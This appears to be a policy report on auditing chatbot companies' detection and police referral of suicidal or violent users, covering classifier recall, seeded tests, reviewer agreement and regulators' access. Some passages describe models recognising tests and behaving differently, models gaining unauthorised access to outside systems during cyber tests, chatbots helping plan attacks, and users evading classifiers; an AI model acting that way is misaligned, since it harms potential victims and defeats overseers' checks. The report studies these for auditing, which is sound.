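*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with such a chatbot, Ash, whose maker employs four of the six authors. A language model acting as a judge read every conversation four times, looking for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians then read the conversations that the judge had flagged but Ash's own safety classifier had not, and confirmed 80 real cases. The chatbot had still given the user crisis resources in 77 of these, so both safeguards failed in three. The classifier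 had caught 456 of the conversations that the judge flagged. Its recall among the cases that the judge found was therefore at most 85% (456/536), the figure if all 456 were real cases.

Clinicians also read 600 conversations drawn at random, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had offered crisis resources in each. By the rule of three, Stamatis and colleagues put the failure rate at no more than 0.5% of all conversations. But that figure counts the 594 conversations in which there was nothing for Ash to miss. With only six relevant cases, the judge's recall could be as low as 54%, the lower end of the study's confidence interval. If a danger occurred once in a million conversations, a sample of 600 would almost certainly contain no cases of it.

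### Other ways to find misses

A classifier also scores the conversations it does not flag, so an auditor can concentrate on those just below the cut-off. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* gives some support for this approach, reporting that when ChatGPT fails to block harmful content, the classifier has usually underestimated its severity. Suppose eight of the ten missed threats in the example are among the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations. One person could read all 100,000 in about a year. An auditor with less time could read a random tenth and multiply the number of threats found by ten.

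This method tends to overstate recall because it misses threats with very low scores. In the example, the auditor would find eight misses instead of ten and put recall at 90/98, or 92%. Messages from people in danger can score very low. One Ash user had devised a private code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts, and Ash's classifier did not flag later messages written only in the code. The chatbot, which had the explanation of the code, interpreted them correctly. A second classifier or a language model that reads whole conversations can therefore find some of these cases, though it may miss some of the same ones as the first classifier.

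In a seeded test, the auditor places fictitious dangerous conversations in the live system and counts how many it catches, so there is no need to search for real ones. If the system flags 180 out of 200, its recall for conversations of that sort is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 85% to 93%. The scripts bias this estimate, because auditors who write "I am going to shoot my former boss on Friday" will get a higher figure than those who spread hints over several evenings, and nobody knows which mixture of the two would match real conversations.

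The auditor can also start from known attacks, find the attackers' accounts and check what the company did about them. These cases are real, but few and not typical. A list of completed attacks leaves out every attack that a referral prevented, so it makes detection look worse than it is. Adding people whom police arrested before they could attack introduces the opposite bias, because police may have learned of some of them from the company. Both lists omit attackers whose chatbot use nobody discovered.

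If the three methods give similar estimates, the auditor can have some confidence in them. If estimated recall is 95% with seeded tests but 50% with known attackers, the scripts are probably too easy.

### Published measurements of harm classifiers

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compared three filters on 1,800 simulated messages, half of which described a crisis such as suicide, abuse, psychosis or violence towards others. Two clinicians labelled the messages. The researchers repeated the comparison on 794 human-written messages about suicide and self-harm from a dataset published by NVIDIA. They also calculated what the filters' precision (the share of flagged messages that do describe a crisis) would be on the simulated messages if 2% of them, rather than half, described a crisis.

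| Filter | Recall, simulated messages | Specificity, simulated messages | Recall, human-written messages | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 99.0% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 71.6% |
| OpenAI | 41.9% | 99.9% | 88.2% | 89.5% |
| NVIDIA | 75.9% | 75.6% | 90.7% | 6.0% |

OpenAI's filter had a recall of 42% on the simulated messages and 88% on the other set. A likely reason for the gap is that the simulated set included crises for which the filter has no category. A company could truthfully quote either figure, so an auditor would have to ask which messages it came from.

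The filter made by Verily, a health-technology company, did best in the company's own test. Eight of the nine authors work at Verily and own shares in it. About 91% of the crisis messages were explicit, and the filter judged each message on its own, which is easier than spotting a plan that emerges over days. If the filter performed equally well where one conversation in a million was dangerous, it would raise about 8,000 false alarms for each threat it caught.

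Subtler messages are harder to classify. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) sorts messages by the severity of suicide risk and reports F1 scores, which are the harmonic mean of precision and recall and run from 0 to 1. Scores for suicidal ideation ranged from 0.154 for OpenAI's moderation tool to 0.324 for the best method, although that class had only 54 messages. Moderation tools scored above 0.7 on messages about suicide attempts, partly because they applied that label too freely.

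Performance also varies by type of harm. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), a test of how well filters apply written safety policies, Meta's Llama Guard 4 had an average recall of 59% on the Reddit portion, but its recall ranged from 36% to 92% across risk categories. An average could therefore hide poor detection in the one category that matters to an auditor of police referrals. These studies all test filters on prepared text, so they don't show how often a company's live system catches somebody who is planning violence.

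### Seeded tests of the whole chain

A seeded test can cover the reviewers and managers as well as the classifier. The auditor opens an ordinary account, holds a scripted conversation over several days, and records whether the system flags the conversation, when a person opens it, and what that person decides. One or two senior people at the company need to know about the test. The police also need to know, so that they don't investigate a fictitious attacker. The auditor should run only a few cases, because each one takes reviewers' time away from real cases.

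In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested how OpenAI handles user reports, which are one way a company can detect problems. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, obtained harmful answers from ChatGPT about suicide and eating disorders, and reported 20 of them through OpenAI's form for European users. Within two weeks OpenAI had replied to only one report, after seven days, and the reply didn't identify which report it concerned, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. OpenAI might have acted on the others without replying, but checking this would require access to the company's records.

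*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes how researchers validated VERA-MH, an open-source safety test for chatbots. They wrote ten user profiles with four levels of suicide risk and varying willingness to disclose it. Language models playing these users produced 90 conversations with chatbots, and clinicians rated the conversations independently, without knowing which chatbot they were reading. An auditor of police referrals could use the same method, with profiles of potential attackers and threat assessors as the raters. Some profiles should describe harmless users, such as a novelist researching a shooting, because a test with only dangerous users cannot measure false alarms.

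### How chatbots treat suicidal or violent users

Most published tests with fictitious users are model evaluations. They measure the chatbot's replies, which are only part of a company's safeguards. Auditors can still learn from these tests how to write scripts and where simple scripts fail.

CCDH and the broadcaster CNN tested whether ten chatbots would help plan violence in November and December 2025. Researchers posing as 13-year-old boys worked through 18 scenarios, including school shootings and bombings of synagogues, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time, while Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses. A government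 auditor could rerun these scenarios and check whether each company flagged the accounts.

Tests that stop after one reply can be much too easy. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) held 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down up to ten suggestions of outside help, and then changed the subject to medieval history. Every chatbot recommended outside help at the start, nearly always in its first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it after a single refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 refusals.

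Persistence alone is a poor measure of safety. After the user changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but kept asking about safety after a refusal. In all five product lines where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions, the newer one was less persistent, so an audit result for one version may not hold for the next.

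*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) simulated vulnerable users, including a suicidal teenage girl, and recorded high-intensity harm in 8–12% of cases for Claude and 10–23% for GPT-5.5. Its examples include a problematic reply from Gemini 3.1 Pro in the 11th turn and one from Grok 4.3 in the 20th, so a test that stopped after ten turns would have missed both.

Chatbots can appear to respond less safely in real conversations than in scripted tests. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence in 17% of cases. The gap does not prove that the scripts are unrealistic, because the people and models in these logs differ from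 those in the scripted tests, but it is a good reason to check the scripts against real logs.

OpenAI's own results need similar care. Its automated tests in 2025 rated a new version of GPT-5 as compliant in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI had chosen those conversations because models tend to fail on them, so 9% is not the error rate for ordinary users. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that a later update improved safe responses by 16% in long conversations about harming others. It gives no starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 50% to 58% or from 80% to 93%.

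### Models that recognise tests

A chatbot that can tell a test from a real conversation may behave better in the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 language models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

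A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' remarks that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. But it also cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, and a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to have recognised the evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on experiments with 37 open models, warns that safety claims from benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of this awareness the researchers measured.

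The problem weakens tests of chatbots' replies most, because a good result may only show how the chatbot behaves when it recognises a test. It could also affect detection, since some classifiers are language models. A classifier that treats an artificial-sounding threat as fiction would miss seeded cases more often than real ones, and the auditor would underestimate recall. Human reviewers can spot tests too, especially when the account is new and has no history of ordinary use.

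Auditors can make test conversations harder to recognize by giving test accounts an ordinary history and basing scripts on real conversations. They could also ask a language model to pick out the seeded conversations from a set of real ones. The auditors would then rewrite any that the model finds easily. Li and colleagues found that some chatbots' style makes their transcripts look more like tests than those of other chatbots. Auditors should therefore hold seeded conversations in the live product, so that its own chatbot writes the replies.

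### Replaying old cases under new criteria

When a company changes its criteria, an auditor can apply the new criteria to old files to see which decisions change. OpenAI's claim that it would now refer the June 2025 account rests on a single file, reread after the attack. In a fairer test, the auditor would remove everything added to each file after the original decision, along with any other hint of the outcome, and mix that file with several hundred similar ones. Reviewers who had not seen the files before would then decide each case. Bank supervisors order comparable look-back reviews of old transactions.

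The result should include how many more harmless people the new criteria would refer to the police. Suppose the old criteria led to ten referrals from 1,000 files and the new ones lead to 40. The auditor would examine the 30 additional files for evidence of danger and, where possible, find out what those users did next. If those files belong to the one known attacker and 29 people who were writing fiction, the change looks less impressive than it does in the company's account of the single case.

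Replays can also test the periodic reassessment of automated thresholds that O'Leary promised Canada's government. The auditor would run the same stored conversations through the classifier at the old and new cut-offs. In the example of 100 million conversations, a lower cut-off might catch 95 threats instead of 90 but wrongly flag 0.5% of the rest instead of 0.1%. Reviewers would receive about 400,000 more false alarms, or 80,000 for each extra threat. With the same number of reviewers, the longer queue could delay urgent cases and cancel out the gain.

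A replay depends on what the company has kept. If it deletes the conversations of banned users after a few months, the auditor can replay only recent decisions. A replay also tests the design of the review process more than its daily operation, because reviewers in a study have time and attention that they may lack on a busy shift.

### Checking whether reviewers agree

If two trained reviewers read the same file and reach different decisions, the outcome depends on who was on duty. To measure this, the auditor gives the same files to several reviewers separately. The percentage of files on which they agree is misleading when referrals are rare, since two people who almost always say no will agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

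κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each reviewer chooses each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

In an invented example, two reviewers each read the same 1,000 files and refer 20. Ten files are referred by both reviewers and 970 by neither, so their observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is 98%. They would agree on 96.08% of files by chance (0.02² + 0.98²). Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. The company could truthfully report 98% agreement, even though each reviewer referred only half of the files the other did.

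Published rates of agreement between raters vary with the difficulty of the task. The two clinicians in Nelson and colleagues' study reached a kappa of 0.99, but they were mostly separating explicit statements of crisis from messages about things like appointments and insurance. Nepal and colleagues used a language model to code chatbots' replies and kept only the measures on which its kappa with a human rater exceeded 0.60, which ranged from 0.68 to 0.88. Clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed 71–77% of the time, which would correspond to a kappa of only 0.42 to 0.54 if they had approved half of the replies.

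Reviewers may disagree often because they need better training or because the referral threshold is vague. The auditor can find out which by asking them to write down the reason for each decision. Reviewers can also agree and still be wrong if they all follow the same bad guidance.

### Measuring delay

A correct referral can reach the police too late. The company's systems should record when the user wrote the message, when the classifier flagged it, when a person opened the case, when somebody decided to refer it, and when the police received the report. The auditor uses these times to calculate how long each step took and find where cases are delayed. They should check nights, weekends and public holidays separately, and compare the times in the company's log with police records for some of the referrals.

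Average and median response times hide the cases that matter most. If reviewers open 95% of urgent flags within an hour and the rest after four days, the median is still under an hour. An auditor would therefore ask for the slowest 5% and read some of those files. The calculation should also include unresolved cases, because leaving them out makes responses look faster than they are when a backlog is growing.

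Governments can't answer these questions from companies' published figures. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the median time for a category of content is the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many reports each contains. If three subcategories had medians of zero, one and 100 hours, the category's figure would be one hour even if nearly all the reports were in the slowest subcategory. The letter also defines "0 hours" as between one and 30 minutes, which is reasonable for most moderation but coarse for an attack in progress.

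### Recognising banned users who return

To test whether a company recognises banned users who return, the auditor opens accounts, gets them banned for scripted violent conversations, and then opens new ones. Some of the new accounts reuse a phone number or payment card, others share only the device, and the hardest to detect share only the subject and style of the conversations. The auditor records how many the company recognises at each level of disguise and how long it takes. If the company recognises none of 20 returning accounts at one level, its true success rate at that level is probably below 15%, by the rule of three.

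A company's count of repeat bans leaves out returning users it failed to recognise, so it can't be used to measure what share of them the company catches. Van Rootselaar's two accounts are confirmed to belong to the same person, so an auditor could check which details they had in common and whether the current system would match them. A handful of such pairs from police files would usefully supplement the seeded accounts.

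The auditor must also look for false matches, which can occur when siblings share a computer or a phone company reassigns an old number. A system that bans everyone with any connection to a banned user would score well on recall but lock out people who had done nothing wrong.

### Skills and computing for each test

Gomez and colleagues distinguish tests of the AI model from audits of the surrounding systems. Model tests need scarce specialists and dedicated infrastructure, while ordinary IT and security auditors already have many of the skills to audit the surrounding systems. Audits of decision-making and oversight need the least technical equipment. Testing a safety protocol involves all three kinds of work.

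| Test | Skills | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Walkthrough | Process auditing, with an engineer to explain classifiers and cut-offs | Almost none |
| Closed-case sample | Threat assessment, mental health, statistics | A secure case viewer |
| Sampling by classifier score | Machine learning, statistics, database work | Large if a second model must rescore all conversations |
| Seeded tests | Threat assessment, scriptwriting, undercover account management | Small for accounts run by hand, moderate for thousands of simulated users |
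| Replay | Threat assessment, machine learning | Small for human decisions, large for new classifier cut-offs |
| Reviewer agreement | Survey design, statistics | A spreadsheet |
| Delay | Log analysis, IT auditing | An ordinary database |
| Returning users | Fraud investigation, security engineering | Small, plus separate phones, cards and devices |

A small team can do some of this work. Nepal and three colleagues collected 41,450 chatbot replies through a commercial service that gives access to many models. The Ash audit used a language model for 80,000 readings, and clinicians then had to review fewer than 1,000 conversations.

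Rescoring every conversation in the invented example would be the largest job. At 2,000 tokens (word fragments) each, 100 million conversations come to 200 billion tokens. At an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens, one pass would cost $20,000. A stronger model might cost 50 times as much, or $1 million. An auditor would therefore probably filter the conversations with the cheaper model first, then use the stronger model and human experts on those that remained.

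## Access to records, systems and staff

Anyone can hold a scripted conversation with a chatbot. But an auditor needs the company's records, test access to its software and time with its staff to learn whether the system flagged the conversation, who read it and what that person decided.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

| Item | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Every dated version of the usage policy, referral threshold and reviewers' guidance | Which rule applied on the day of a decision | Whether staff knew the rule or followed it |
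| Classifier cut-offs and their change history | When detection became stricter or looser, and who approved the change | How many dangerous conversations the classifier misses |
| Flag logs | What the system flagged, when, and with what score | Conversations the system never scored |
| Decision logs | Who closed or escalated each case, and how long it took | Why they did so |
| Reviewers' notes and internal messages | The reasons people gave at the time | Reasons nobody wrote down |
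| Staffing rosters | How many reviewers were on duty, with which languages and training | How well they judged the cases |
| Test access to classifiers | How the software handles messages the auditor chooses | How common such messages are, and what reviewers do with the flags |
| Interviews | Unwritten rules, pressure from managers, disagreements | Whether people remember accurately |

These items are more useful together than separately. Suppose the decision log lists 1,200 cases closed on a Saturday, and the roster lists three reviewers on eight-hour shifts that day. Then the reviewers had an average of 72 seconds per case, too little time to read several evenings of conversation.

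Interviews help most when people at the company disagreed, as they did over the June 2025 account. The decision log may show who closed the case, and messages from that week may record the argument. An auditor would still want to question people on both sides separately, and to choose them from the log rather than from the company's list.

The auditor also has to check that the records are complete. If the classifier's log contains 41,200 flags for a month and the review queue received only 40,900, someone must account for the other 300. Such gaps can be accidental. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a further set of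 transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed the missing set in August while assembling files for the evaluation group METR.

### What the protocols alone leave unknown

An auditor who reads only the protocols cannot tell how much of a company's traffic the safeguards cover. In May 2025 Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. Those classifiers did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 Risk Report, part of a series assessing the dangers of its own models. A test message from a contractor's account could have exposed the gap much earlier.

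OpenAI's written protocols would leave comparable gaps in the Canadian review. The Canadian AI Safety Institute would not learn from them how long the queue gets on a busy night, how often managers turn down referrals that specialists recommend, or whether anyone reopened old files after the criteria changed.

A company's summaries of its own data need checking too. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report using non-public material and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because other evidence supported it.

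### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Black-box, white-box and grey-box access differ in how much of a piece of software a tester can see. With black-box access, the tester submits inputs and sees only the outputs. With white-box access, the tester can also examine the internal workings, such as the code, the numerical parameters a model has learned and its training data. Grey-box access lies between the two and might include a classifier's scores and cut-offs without its code.

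An ordinary ChatGPT account gives black-box access to the chatbot but almost no access to the harm-detection system, because users do not normally see when the system flags them. An auditor therefore needs a test connection that returns the system's classification of each message.

Suppose the classifier's cut-off for flagging a message is 0.80. With black-box access, a message that scores 0.79 looks the same as one that scores 0.05, since the classifier flags neither. With grey-box access, the auditor can see that the first scored just below the cut-off and can sample other conversations that did too. White-box access might reveal why the classifier gave that score. For instance, the people who labelled its training examples may have marked every violent story as harmless, which would teach the classifier not to flag a violent plan that a user presents as fiction.

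Grey-box access is probably enough for most audits of detection and referral. Examining a model's parameters takes scarce specialists, and companies guard the parameters closely. But even full access to the software would not show auditors why OpenAI's leaders made their June 2025 decision.

### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. Outside experts with secure access to confidential information would check a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. The risks in scope include deliberate misuse and the facilitation of self-harm, so the audits would cover much of what a safety protocol deals with.

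| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Draw conclusions mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Peak of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess company-level risks more fully | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
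| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A review of documents that OpenAI selected would give little assurance on this scale, however skilled the reviewers. An auditor would need something close to AAL-2 to establish whether staff followed the protocol in June 2025, because they would have to check the leaders' account against logs and interviews. Even then, they could not entirely rule out that someone had withheld or altered a record.

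Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as models, software and users' behaviour change. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions no longer apply. For a finding about OpenAI's detection, auditors would therefore record the classifier version and the cut-off, and a new cut-off would require a new test.

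### Who may read users' conversations

People tell chatbots about illnesses, crimes and other people's secrets. Company reviewers already read some of these conversations. An audit adds outside readers, whose legal position depends on who they work for.

Access to personal information is legally simplest for a private firm that the company hires. Canada's federal private-sector privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, lets a company pass personal information to a contractor for processing, though the company remains responsible for it. OpenAI could probably use such a contract for an audit if it had told users about such checks.

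A government auditor faces more obstacles. Without the user's consent, a company can generally disclose information at a government body's request only if the body identifies its lawful authority to obtain it. In *R. v. Spencer* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a police request to an internet provider did not by itself create that authority. A minister's request to the Canadian institute appears not to create it either, although a statutory power to demand records could provide it. Because the institute is part of a federal department, the Privacy Act also limits it to collecting personal information that relates directly to its programmes or activities.

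Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company could justify an audit as a legal obligation if a law required it, or otherwise as a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion on users. Conversations about suicidal thoughts also count as health data, which needs a further justification.

In *R. v. Jarvis* (2002), a tax case, the Supreme Court of Canada held that officials may not use audit powers once the main purpose of their inquiry is to establish criminal liability. By analogy, police should not be able to use an audit of OpenAI to search users' conversations without a warrant.

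The audit plan needs a rule for what an auditor should do if they come across a user who seems about to attack someone. For example, the auditor could take the file to the company's senior reviewer at once, and contact the police directly if the company does not act within an hour.

### Reducing exposure step by step

Auditors can answer most questions without reading anything private. For example, the invented company from the previous section closed 20,000 flagged cases in a year. An auditor can write a query that counts those cases by category, waiting time and outcome, and the company can run it and return only the totals. Very small totals need rounding, because "one referral" in a small town may identify a person.

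The auditor must also check that the query works. If it finds only 17 of 20 test accounts the auditor has placed in the system, it is missing records. Software can also narrow very large searches. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic ran a first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, which picked out 9.2 million for its Claude model to review. The transcripts came from sources such as tests and training, but a company could search users' conversations in the same way. An auditor would want to try the software on known cases first, since the company's earlier search had missed one.

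Threat assessors have to read the conversations in the 400 closed cases in the sample. Redaction software can first remove names, addresses and account details. It works best when it replaces each name with a consistent label, such as "former boss" or "school A", because assessors need to know whether a user keeps returning to the same target. Deleting every reference to a person or place could remove the evidence of danger. Even after redaction, a user's job, illness and home town may identify them.

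The assessors can then read the files on the company's premises, in a secure room without phones or internet. The computer records each file they open, and they leave with their verdicts and coded reasons but no copies of the files. Somebody, preferably a privacy officer from outside the audited department, must check their notes for personal details. On-site review lets the company see which files interest the auditor, so it could prepare explanations or warn staff. The assessors can make this harder by also opening some unrelated files.

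If the assessors object to 12 of the 400 decisions, they may need the unredacted text of those 12. Outsiders would then have read 2% of the closed cases, and at most 0.06% without redactions.

Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI-generated summaries or analyses when information is too sensitive to share directly. These would suit questions such as how many conversations mention a weapon. They are riskier for judging an individual case, because a summary may omit a sentence that should concern the reviewer.

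### Trade secrets and evasion

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. These are weaker reasons for withholding information from an auditor bound to secrecy than from the public. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share confidential material with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers.

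Canada's Access to Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from public release, so OpenAI's records would have some protection if the Canadian institute held them. A referral protocol is also less valuable to a competitor than a training method. A company that withheld its reviewers' guidance from an auditor as a trade secret would need to explain how a rival could use that guidance.

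The risk of evasion is a better argument for secrecy. A user who knows that a classifier scores messages one at a time can split a plan across several messages, and one who knows that reviewers look for a named target can leave the name out. Numerical thresholds are especially easy to evade. Canadian banks must report cash deposits of $10,000 or more, so people who want to avoid a report make several smaller deposits.

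Publishing the referral test in general terms gives away much less, because a user cannot calculate how to stay just below "reasonable grounds to suspect". Users also have an interest in knowing what could lead a company to report them to the police. Companies could therefore publish the referral test, the categories of forbidden use and the yearly number of referrals, as Geist proposes, while showing cut-offs, word lists and methods for recognising banned users only to auditors.

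### Pre-release review in the United States

Governments have so far gained much of their access to AI companies by agreement. In June 2026, OpenAI said it would let the US government review its models before release, under an executive order from President Trump that companies may choose to follow (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

Pre-release review is mainly model evaluation, so it would not show officials how OpenAI handles a dangerous user. A company can also change its cut-offs or referral criteria between releases, when no review is due.

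Companies have reasons to cooperate with Washington even when an order is voluntary. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

### The UK institute's interrupted access

Leading companies have also let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test models before release. However, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in early September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model. Stan writes that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, and quotes the company's statement that the model was available only to a set of American organisations.

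On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days earlier (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. A US official told Politico that the government had the same policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

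The Trump administration then reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On 1 December the institute published tests in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in every completed run. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, which suggests that OpenAI had cooperated. The results do not establish that the institute had the models before their release. The institute said it expected to test other companies' frontier models.

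Bloomberg describes the British institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, yet a request from another government put its access in doubt. The Canadian institute could face the same problem with unreleased American models. The US government would have less reason to object to Canadian officials examining records about Canadian users, but the institute would still need OpenAI's consent.

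### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic come closer to an audit, because they examine the company's claims about its own safeguards. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither.

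The three reviewers agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could have reached the same conclusion about the overall risk but overestimated the monitoring. In an audit of referrals, case files would provide the kind of evidence that those examples gave the reviewers.

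On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it would give six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its own risk teams, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic gave up its veto over publication but can still require redactions in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. The rule on customer data restricts what METR publishes but doesn't specify how many users' conversations its researchers may read.

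Redaction can still leave the public with little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

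Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two in the public version of its August report but considered a higher figure plausible in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Brinsa adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

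Redactions mattered less in the pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI covered by METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Except where METR noted otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Anthropic compares its new arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of placing supervisors inside large banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has published unwelcome findings despite its dependence on Anthropic. But if Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could do little more than announce that it had lost access.

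## Legal powers to demand information, inspect and order changes

Anthropic can end METR's access, and OpenAI can refuse any request from the Canadian AI Safety Institute. A statute can end this dependence on consent by letting officials make demands that a company must obey.

In early December 2026, Canada had no such statute for chatbots, only a bill. The closest law in force was the federal privacy statute, which lets the privacy commissioner take evidence on oath and enter business premises but not order a company to change its practices. The commissioner can examine how OpenAI collects and shares personal information, but no federal regulator is responsible for assessing whether the company's referral threshold is set appropriately.

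### What an audit loses without each power

Without a power to demand documents, auditors read only what the company chooses to give them. The company can hand over its referral protocol and withhold the e-mails in which managers explained how to apply it. The power should let officials demand documents by description, such as all messages about one account in June 2025, because outsiders can't know what a file is called.

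A company may delete documents innocently, under an ordinary retention schedule, before officials demand them. Officials therefore need the power to order companies to preserve records on the first day of an inquiry, before they know which records matter. In January 2026 the European Commission ordered the social network X to keep its internal documents about the chatbot Grok until the end of the year.

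The power to summon employees and question them under oath lets an auditor fill gaps in the records when employees decline a voluntary interview. A summons also helps employees who want to talk but have signed confidentiality agreements. Without this power, an auditor of the June 2025 decision might hear only from people OpenAI put forward.

The power to enter premises matters less at a chatbot company than at a factory because most of the evidence is data. But an unannounced visit lets officials see how reviewers work on an ordinary night and copy files before anyone can alter them.

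An auditor with no power to run tests has only an ordinary user account, which the company may ban, and must rely on the company's own figure for recall.

A regulator with few engineers can get expertise if the law lets it require a report from an outside specialist at the company's expense. Otherwise it must pay for a specialist from its own budget or rely on a consultant the company chose.

Once auditors find a problem, a regulator that can't order changes can only give advice, and if it can't publish the findings, the company's account is the only public one. Fines deter bad practice, but auditors also need them to deter obstruction. A company is better off withholding a log if the penalty for doing so is smaller than the penalty for what the log reveals.

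### Bill C-34's duties for chatbots

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, and the House of Commons began second-reading debate on 21 October. By 5 December the heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The bill must then pass the House and the Senate before cabinet decides when its provisions take effect.

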